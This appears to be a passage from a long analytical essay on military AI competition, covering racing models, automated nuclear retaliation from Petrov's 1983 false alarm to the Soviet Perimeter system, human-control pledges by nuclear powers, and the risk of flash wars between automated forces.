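Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis to show how far competition can push governments. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The Harvard Gazette (2007) gives the same range but attributes it to historians, who were judging in hindsight the odds of a war that would have killed an estimated 100 million people. Either way, the figure is a rough judgement about a terrible war that probably would not have caused extinction.

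The Cuban missile crisis shows leaders running an enormous risk to avoid a strategic setback, but also refusing a larger risk. Kennedy chose a blockade, although his counsel, Theodore Sorensen, recalled that most of the president's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba and then invade. According to Time, General Earle Wheeler told Kennedy that "the full gamut of military action" was the lowest-risk course, and General Curtis LeMay warned that many people would see a blockade as weak.

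The generals had misjudged the danger. According to the Harvard Gazette, American participants learned at reunions after the Cold War that the Soviet Union had placed nine tactical nuclear missiles in Cuba for use against an invasion, and that field commanders could fire them without asking Moscow. An adviser who understood military operations well could still recommend the option most likely to start a nuclear war, believing it was the safest.

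The historian Michael Dobbs concludes, in Connecticut Public's *On The Brink* (2008), that by the end of the crisis Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were "pretty much on the same side", both trying to escape it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later planned to add to his memoir a discussion of whether any government has the moral right to put all people under the threat of nuclear destruction. These attitudes suggest that the men did not think a one-in-three chance of nuclear war was worth taking. However, they changed course when the danger was immediate, and they had days to do it. Officials usually decide how much to automate in peacetime, when the catastrophe is still hypothetical.

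### Superiority and accidents

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argues that a leader can't escape the dilemma by staying far enough ahead. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he accepts the reasons for seeking technological superiority but writes that superiority "is not synonymous with security". Superior weapons may deter an enemy from attacking, but they don't prevent accidents, which will become more common as complex new technologies interact in unexpected ways. Danzig expects that the American security establishment will, on a number of occasions, lose control of what it creates.

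Danzig adds that rivals soon copy new technology, and many will have lower safety standards and less money to spend on precautions. A state that leads the competition may therefore increase the risk of accidents abroad as well as at home. In the two-state game, the risk from abroad is the term 0.1*E*, which a side still faces if it shows restraint but its rival automates. Danzig concludes that the United States must help its opponents keep control of their own systems. He also thinks that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, so a leader who asked for the 10 percent figure in the Overview's example could not get it.

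### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors give up to win a race, rather than whether they join one. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

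A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore plays the same role as *L*/*E* in the two-state game.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the added risk to those wins lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so each team chooses that safety level, or full safety if the number is 1 or more. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With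 five such teams, the risk is 80 percent. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, they take full precautions.

Knowing how capable the teams are can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, *μ* = 2 and maximum enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and about 42 percent if everyone knows every team's. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Intelligence about an enemy's strength might have the same effect on armed forces. Information about an enemy's precautions might be reassuring, but the model does not cover it.

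The model supports the view that hostility and competition can erode safety even when everyone would suffer from a disaster. It also shows that this can happen gradually, without any leader having to choose between extinction and defeat. But the model's teams compete in a single race, and only the winner's precautions matter. Armed forces adopt many systems over decades and can learn from accidents short of disaster, and the loser's systems may be as dangerous as the winner's.

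### Whether this is an arms race

Paul Scharre, also of the Center for a New American Security, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while in an arms race it exceeded 10 percent and could reach 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent. He also called the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition", in which success depends on how well an organisation can absorb the technology.

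AI is also not a weapon in itself. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares it to electricity or the combustion engine. *AI and Arms Races*, from CEPA, another Washington think tank, adds that the leading AI companies are not building weapons, and that progress can be measured in so many ways that choosing certain measures can make either country appear to be ahead.

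These are good reasons to avoid comparisons with battleships, but they barely weaken the argument about human control. A small share of the budget can still grow quickly. More importantly, spending is a poor measure of how much control an army has given to machines, because it can remove a human approval step from its software at almost no cost. The separation between companies and armed forces has also weakened. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, ordered its officials to get the newest commercial models to its forces within 30 days of public release.

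Scharre still thinks the competition could do harm. He calls it a security dilemma, in which states could automate to keep pace with each other and all end up less secure. He compares it to the use of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed the gas partly out of fear of French research, and it increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either much of an advantage.

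Scharre also worries about a "race to the bottom on safety", in which armed forces field systems before testing them properly. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so armed forces can neglect safety even without an arms race. Scharre stresses that nobody knowingly chose to accept a fatal crash. Organisations under pressure may distort their own view of a risk, which makes an accidental gamble easier to imagine than the deliberate one the Overview describes.

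### Race talk and the case against racing

Some critics think that talking about a race helps to create one. Scharre argued in a 2019 essay, summarised by CNAS (2019), that the greatest danger for each country, more than falling behind, was that a shared belief in a race would make everyone deploy unsafe systems. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, write that race talk "manufactures" a security dilemma, because each government takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. They also expect race talk to push officials to delegate too much to AI systems at the expense of oversight.

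The two law professors add that the race has no finish line. AI knowledge spreads quickly, so whoever is ahead often speeds up their competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. If leads are that short, a state that falls behind for a while is unlikely to face a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips. A short lead could also be enough for a state planning a surprise attack.

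Arbel and Tokson do not measure the effect of race talk, so it is hard to tell how much it matters. A government would probably respond to its rival's weapons and budgets even if nobody used the word "race". Language may have more influence on how bad defeat seems. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A leader who believes this will give *L* a very high value, which makes the gamble more attractive.

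In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the logic of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of thinking. They address the belief that whoever builds AGI first could dominate the world. They start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, where each side gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, which leads both sides to race.

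They then change two of the numbers. They reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing increases the risk of war, misuse and loss of control. They also reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate for long, since rivals might steal its models or attack its data centres. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint, and they write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a state still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains a point if its rival races. Any doubt about the rival is therefore a reason to race.

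Their case therefore depends on another claim, that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. That effect could change the result considerably. In the two-state game above, suppose that *E*/*L* is 3 and that B will certainly automate if A does. A should then restrain if it thinks there is more than about a 31 percent chance that B would also restrain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research that found little evidence, as of 2025, that China was pursuing a race to AGI. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

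### The reply that restraint invites defeat

Supporters of rapid development think this last case is close to reality, or that a government has to plan as if it were. In a debate described in *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, one team argued that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk. They said the United States could not wait for proper legislation, so it was better to have an imperfect strategy now than to wait for a perfect one. Hill and Gerras argue similarly for American leadership in lethal AI.

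History gives this view some support. Jervis warns that leaders who are very aware of the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour. British leaders in the 1930s believed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and their conciliatory policy "helped destroy Europe". Many critics of racing partly agree. Scharre writes that the United States can recognise the risks of military AI without giving it up, just as it can recognise the dangers of nuclear weapons without disarming alone. He wants the country to compete while testing its systems thoroughly and encouraging its rivals to do the same.

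In the January 2026 memorandum, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth described an "AI arms race" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what its makers intend. Like the choice in the Overview, this comparison is between a danger from the technology and a danger from the enemy. But it does not show that the officials involved would accept a 10 percent chance of extinction, because the memorandum gives no probabilities and "imperfect alignment" could mean anything from a faulty logistics forecast to a loss of control over weapons.

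The same memorandum lists testing, evaluation and certification rules among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". Tests are one of the few ways a government can find out whether a system's chance of failure is closer to 1 percent or to 10. On the figures above, with even odds in the war, automation stops being worthwhile when the failure would be 49.5 times as bad as defeat if its chance is 1 percent, but only 5.4 times as bad if its chance is 10 percent.

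## How could automatic retaliation turn a false alarm into a war?

### From a false signal to a real attack

A warning sensor can report an attack that isn't happening because a part has broken, sunlight has struck it at an unusual angle, or somebody has loaded a training recording by mistake. Such errors do little harm if a person weighs the report before anyone acts on it. With automated retaliation, nobody does. Officials decide in advance what counts as an attack and how to answer it, and the system applies their rule as soon as its sensors report a match. When the report is false, the "retaliation" is really a first strike. The other side then sees real missiles and has a real reason to fire back. (If its response is automatic too, the exchange can speed up further, which the next section examines.)

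States consider automatic retaliation mainly because they would have so little time to respond to an attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take only about ten minutes. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground may plan to fire them before the enemy's arrive, a policy that strategists call *launch on warning*. Officers first have to detect the attack and evaluate the signal, so the leader may have only a few minutes to decide.

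Software checks whether the signal meets its definition of an attack. An officer can still use those minutes to ask why the enemy would attack today, and why it would use so few missiles, and to telephone someone at another radar station. But these doubts are useful only if the officer has information that doesn't come from the faulty system, and has permission to act on it.

### MonsterMind

Hendrycks and colleagues write that there is "already willingness to let computer systems retaliate automatically". Their evidence is MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme revealed by a leak in 2014. The NSA was developing it to detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure without human help, and the leak suggested that a later version might also strike back automatically.

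The leaker, former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, described the programme in an interview with *Wired* magazine and worried that it would hit the wrong target. Attackers usually route their traffic through other people's computers, so an attack that seems to come from Russia may come from somewhere else, and an automatic counterattack could disable a Russian hospital. In this kind of false alarm, the attack is real but the system misidentifies the attacker.

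MonsterMind is fairly weak evidence of a willingness to automate retaliation. Snowden's account shows that an intelligence agency wanted automatic defence, but companies have let software block hostile traffic for decades, and blocking mainly affects the defender's own network. He described striking back at somebody else's network only as a possibility, and his account does not show that any government had approved doing so automatically.

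### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, protocol required the Soviet Union to treat this as a real attack and answer with a nuclear strike, and it probably would have done so if Petrov had passed the warning on. He judged it a false alarm and ignored it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if an AI had been in control, the alarm could have triggered a nuclear war.

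Petrov gave a slightly different account in later interviews, saying that he telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction rather than ignoring the alarm. The system had shown one missile and then four more, and he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds. He also distrusted the satellites, which were new. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the false alarm. His decision was harder because Soviet pilots had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with Washington were terrible.

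Experts disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. He could not launch anything himself, and his report would have gone to the headquarters of the warning forces, then the General Staff, and finally the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought that the Soviet leadership expected an attack and might well have ordered retaliation in the few minutes it had. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is more sceptical, because commanders would have looked for confirmation from other sources. When Petrov received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that nobody could have ordered a launch on the data of a single system. The mission had an obvious interest in making Soviet forces look safe, but ground radars would have shown an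 empty sky some minutes after the satellite alarm.

"Likely" is therefore too strong for the launch that Petrov is said to have prevented. He removed one of several conditions for a disaster, and other people might have stopped it even if he had not. This does not weaken the argument against automated retaliation, because a fully automated system would have removed those people as well.

The claim about an AI in control depends on the rule its designers give it. A system that fired on satellite data alone would have started a war that night. A system that also required radar confirmation would have waited. So would one that ignored attacks with fewer than 50 missiles, though an enemy who learned of that threshold could exploit it. Designers can fairly easily write a good rule for the last false alarm, but the next one will probably have a cause they have not thought of.

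### How often warning systems fail

There have been several other serious false alarms. In November 1979, computers at the US air defence headquarters in Colorado displayed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar made American screens show incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. In January 1995, Russian radar crews picked up a Norwegian rocket sent to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin.

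Including Petrov's, there were four false alarms in 17 years, two American and two Soviet or Russian, or about one every eight or nine years for each country. This rate is only a rough guide because counting from the first alarm to the last exaggerates it, while an unknown number of others remain secret.

Less serious alarms were far more common. A US Senate inquiry in 1980 counted about 150 in 18 months that required officers to consider whether an attack was under way. Nearly all were resolved at a low level. The rate of one "serious" alarm a decade is therefore what remained after people had screened out many others, and a system that responded to raw signals would have many more chances to go wrong.

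### What a human check is worth

Suppose a state averages one serious false alarm a decade, occurring at random, and the people who check it wrongly approve a launch one time in twenty. Mistaken launches then average 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.15), or about 14 percent. Without the human check, every serious false alarm leads to a launch, and the chance is 1 − *e*^(−3), or about 95 percent.

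Automation could make up for the lost check by producing fewer false alarms. If the check fails with probability *f*, the system must cut false alarms by a factor of 1/*f* to keep the risk the same. Here that means a factor of 20, from one a decade to one in 200 years. The answer changes a great deal with the quality of the check:

| How often the human check fails | Risk of a mistaken launch over 30 years | False alarm rate that gives the same risk without a check |
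|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 3% | One in 1,000 years |
| 1 time in 20 | 14% | One in 200 years |
| 1 time in 5 | 45% | One in 50 years |
| 1 time in 2 | 78% | One in 20 years |

Officers are therefore very hard to replace only if they are careful and have time to think. Armed forces may weaken this human check before they remove it, by leaving officers only seconds to decide or letting them fall into the habit of agreeing with the machine. Removing the officers then adds little further risk, and a study of their performance might even support it.

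Nobody knows the value of *f*. All four alarms above ended without a launch, which is encouraging, but a check that failed half the time would still get four cases right in a row one time in sixteen. On the Soviet submarine in 1962, the required human check did fail, and only Arkhipov's chance presence made up for it.

The false alarm rate of a new system is just as hard to establish. To be 95 percent confident that it is below one in 200 years, engineers would need about 600 years of operation without a false alarm. After 30 years without one, they could conclude only that the rate is probably below one in ten years. They can run many more trials in simulation, but those trials include only the faults that somebody thought to simulate.

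The calculation also treats alarms in calm and tense periods alike, but alarms are most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders are readier to believe them. Suppose leaders think there is a 10 percent chance of attack in the coming week. With one false alarm a decade, and sensors that never miss a real attack, they should consider an alarm that week about 98 percent likely to be genuine. If the true chance of attack is only 0.1 percent, the alarm is about 34 percent likely to be genuine. An exaggerated fear of the enemy can therefore lead people to treat a doubtful alarm as almost certainly real, and software can make the same error if its designers built in the same overestimate.

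### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union came closest to building an automated nuclear response. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the top leadership, it automatically passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official who operated the system. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed everyone in the Kremlin.

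David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the system worked. The high command would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were down, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire special rockets that would fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but decided against it.

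Unlike the system in the "Automated Warfare" story, Perimeter waited for explosions and not just a warning, so a satellite error like the one in 1983 could not have set it off. Requiring several conditions at once also makes a false trigger less likely. If each of two conditions is falsely met once in 1,000 trials and the errors are independent, both errors occur together once in a million trials. But a single event can cause both. An accidental explosion at a Soviet missile base, for example, might shake the sensors and cut the cables. If one error brings the other with it one time in ten, both occur together once in 10,000 trials, a hundred times as often.

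The system could even make a leader less hasty, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow anyway had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning and could wait to see whether anything exploded. But the officers in the bunker would have been poorly placed to doubt the system, since they would have had no contact with their superiors and it would have just indicated that Moscow had probably been destroyed.

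In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build an equivalent. They argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact so much that a president might be unable to respond. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response chosen in advance. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise its aim as deterring nuclear attacks against Washington. Lowther and McGiffin later argued in a second essay that America needed a dead hand "more than ever". Jack Shanahan, the general who then led the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the proposal in 2019, although he was enthusiastic about AI almost everywhere else in the armed forces.

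An automatic response should make a deliberate attack less likely, since an enemy could no longer hope to win by killing the president quickly, but it also exposes the country to its own false alarms. On the figures above, removing the human check raises the risk of a mistaken launch by about 81 percentage points over 30 years. Even perfect deterrence could not make up for this unless the risk of a deliberate attack over the same period was at least that high, which hardly anyone believes. Automatic retaliation would be much easier to justify if false alarms occurred only once in 1,000 years, because the total risk without a check would then be only 3 percent. So the case for an American dead hand depends less on how well it would deter an attack than on whether its warning sensors could be about a hundred times better than the historical record, or on whether it would wait for explosions,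 as Perimeter did.

### Automation as a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz warn that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. Perimeter was defensive, but a state could use a similar system to protect a conquest. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons against anyone who intervened, NATO governments might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would bring a nuclear counterstrike on Russia. The threat could be more credible if an automated system would launch the weapons regardless of that consequence.

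In survey experiments, British members of parliament and members of the public read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, after which Moscow threatened the United Kingdom and other NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. In some versions, Russia had automated the threat. Participants found the automated threats more credible and were more willing to back down.

If British leaders think a nuclear attack would be 100 times as bad as abandoning Estonia, they should back down once they believe the threat has more than a 1 percent chance of being carried out. The chance may be lower than that if it depends on a Russian leader's willingness to commit suicide, but it is far higher if a machine is certain to fire.

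This gives a government a motive for automation besides speed. The threat is most convincing when nobody can cancel it, so the government gains by removing the switch that could stop retaliation after a false alarm. The trigger would also be vaguer than Perimeter's. A nuclear explosion is fairly distinctive, but software would have to determine whether a supply convoy or a reconnaissance flight counts as NATO intervention.

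The experiments do not show that such a threat would work in a real crisis. Participants learned from the scenario that the system existed, but a real government would have to convince its enemies that it had given up control. They might suspect a bluff, since outsiders cannot inspect the software. People may also back down more easily in a questionnaire than when an ally is under attack. Still, the results suggest that some leaders could find automation attractive. North Korea has already moved in this direction with a 2022 law that provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, though this may mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine.

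### Automation as a safeguard

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp were more optimistic in 2024. They argued that AI in nuclear operations carries grave risks but could also reduce the danger of war by improving early warning and making a state's forces better able to survive an attack. Both would give leaders more reason to wait. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, also said AI might identify threats more accurately, but warned that its speed could leave less time for deliberation and for calming a crisis.

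In theory, an AI system that advises an officer is much safer than one that replaces the officer. If it halves serious false alarms and the officer still fails one time in twenty, the 30-year risk falls from 14 to about 7 percent. But the officer may come to trust the better system, and if the officer's failure rate then rises to one in ten, the risk returns to 14 percent. The experiments on deference described earlier suggest this could happen, though they did not test nuclear officers or warnings of this kind.

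AI may also fail in new ways. The UN General Assembly has warned of "hallucinations", the confident false outputs that language models sometimes produce, and of intrusion by outsiders. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decisions. An enemy who can feed false data to a warning system could hide an attack or fake one. False alarms may therefore not be random, since a third party might time one for the worst possible moment.

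AI used outside nuclear command could also make it harder for a government to wait before retaliating. Bracken (2026) notes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI combined with better sensors can help track and destroy mobile targets, including submarines and many missiles. States have relied on these weapons surviving a first strike. A government that begins to doubt they would survive has a stronger reason to launch on warning, even if its warning system is no better than before.

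Two years after their original article, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" in the US Defense Department. Work continued in some areas, such as protecting nuclear command networks against cyberattack, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

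Arms control groups describe faster adoption. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as writing in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that integration has begun before anyone has built the safeguards to manage it. These accounts and Scharre and Depp's assessment may both be true, because the commander was writing about analyzing large amounts of data, which can be useful to a headquarters without being a priority for the whole department. Neither the commander's statement nor Scharre and Depp's assessment describes a system with authority to launch, but analysis can affect a launch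 decision because it helps determine what the president sees.

### What nuclear powers have promised

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. France and the United Kingdom have declared a similar policy, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". These promises cover the information that reaches a leader as well as the decision. On 16 November 2024, the United States and China jointly affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is narrower because it mentions only the decision. Scharre and Depp, who had called for such a commitment, describe the joint statement as a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

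The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It cites the joint American and Chinese statement and the French and British policy, but nothing from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

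No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, with the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Four of the nine states that voted against the resolution had already endorsed human control in their own words, so the votes shouldn't be read as a rejection of human control. They do suggest that nuclear powers prefer to define the commitment themselves. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding.

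Larger groups of states agreed on little in the following year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document, and Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) notes that the conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons. There is still more room for cooperation on AI in nuclear forces than on most other nuclear questions, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

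The United States and China have continued to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working telephone line is one of the few things that could help a person recognise a false alarm in time, but it can't help if a system fires without human approval.

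Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the result in a television interview on 20 November (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said that humans should always be involved in military AI decisions and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but the phrase "major military actions" leaves open which operations count. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

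At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that all nine of those countries boycotted the conference.

### What "human control" leaves undefined

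Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he writes that states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone to account. States have had similar trouble in talks on conventional weapons. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" was a main subject of debate in the 2025 negotiations on autonomous weapons.

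None of the pledges specifies which human must be in control, or when. Perimeter kept a person in the chain, so it might satisfy the wording of the American and Chinese statement, even though that person was an isolated officer whom the system had just put in charge. A president who approved an automatic response in peacetime, months or years before any alarm, could also claim to have made "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Unlike Perimeter, that arrangement would have nobody to question the signal when it arrived.

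The pledges are also vague about what the human must know. Kimball fears that commanders under pressure may receive an algorithm's menu of options that omits more creative ways out of a crisis. Suppose software combines the sensor data, reports a 97 percent chance of attack and recommends one of three strikes, and a president has four minutes to choose. The president formally controls the decision, but unless someone can check the radar data separately, the president's approval depends on the same faulty signal and does little to correct it. The broader American, French and British policies also call for a person to help prepare that information, but none of the three governments has publicly specified how much of it the person must check.

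Finally, rivals cannot easily verify a promise of human control or other limits on automation. Even if a state let inspectors examine its launch software, an engineer could change it after they left.

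## Could automated forces escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it?

### The idea of a flash war

A single automated system can turn a false alarm into a first strike, but a flash war requires automated systems on both sides that respond to each other too fast for people to interrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. They write that a feedback loop between trading algorithms wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes, and that a flash war could do far more lasting harm.

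Paul Scharre compared autonomous weapons to stock-trading algorithms in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for CNAS. He wrote that competing traders hide their algorithms from one another, so nobody can foresee how the algorithms will interact, and that the same would be true of enemy weapons. But war has no arbiter to call "time out", as regulators can by halting trading on a stock market.

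*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how such a war might begin. Two hostile countries deploy swarms of armed drones close to each other during a political crisis. The software has a split second to decide whether the other swarm is attacking, and if it waits, it may lose its own drones. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could start the shooting. Altmann and Sauer favour a ban on autonomous weapons and belong to a group that campaigns for arms control of robots, but they concede that this kind of escalation would not occur against an opponent without such weapons.

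By 2018 Scharre was using the term "flash war" in *Foreign Policy*. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), opened an essay with an imagined flash war in the western Pacific, in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange and nobody is later sure why. Neither side in the story has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and people give the final orders, so a ban on such weapons would not have prevented this war.

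### Aggressive systems and sound systems

Warnings about flash wars often combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that an AI system may tend to choose the harsher response whatever its opponent does. The second is that systems may escalate a conflict by reacting to each other, even if each one behaves sensibly when its makers test it alone.

Altmann and Sauer give a harmless example of automated systems interacting. In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs, each working as programmed, were reacting to each other. One set its price at about 0.998 times its competitor's, to be slightly cheaper, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times its competitor's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds.

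Retaliation can work the same way. Suppose country A answers every attack with a strike *a* times as strong, and country B answers with one *b* times as strong. Each full round then multiplies the violence by *a* × *b*:

| A's response (*a*) | B's response (*b*) | Change per round | Strength after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.5% of the original |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 44% of the original |
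| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 45 times the original |

The last row could describe two countries that ordered strictly proportional retaliation but whose sensors overestimate the damage from each attack by 10 percent. An engineer who tested either system alone would find only a small error. Yet the violence grows 45-fold in 20 rounds, which gives diplomats 20 days to intervene if a round takes a day, but only 20 seconds if it takes a second. The second row is more encouraging, because one side's restraint can end the exchange even though the other side overreacts.

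This model is much simpler than a war, in which forces run out of ammunition, commanders can cap the size of a response, and escalation often means attacking a new kind of target rather than firing more at the old one. But it shows why a government can't rule out a flash war just by making sure its own software isn't aggressive.

Automation also makes mistakes more likely to happen together. If 1,000 officers each have an independent 1 percent chance of misreading a signal, about ten will misread it, and the other 990 can question what they did. If 1,000 weapons run the same software, and it has a 1 percent chance of misreading the signal, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them will misread it and a 1 percent chance that they all will. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases. Scharre points out that people's errors tend to vary from person to person, whereas identical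 systems can all fail in the same way at once. A rival can dismiss ten stray shots as an accident much more easily than a thousand.

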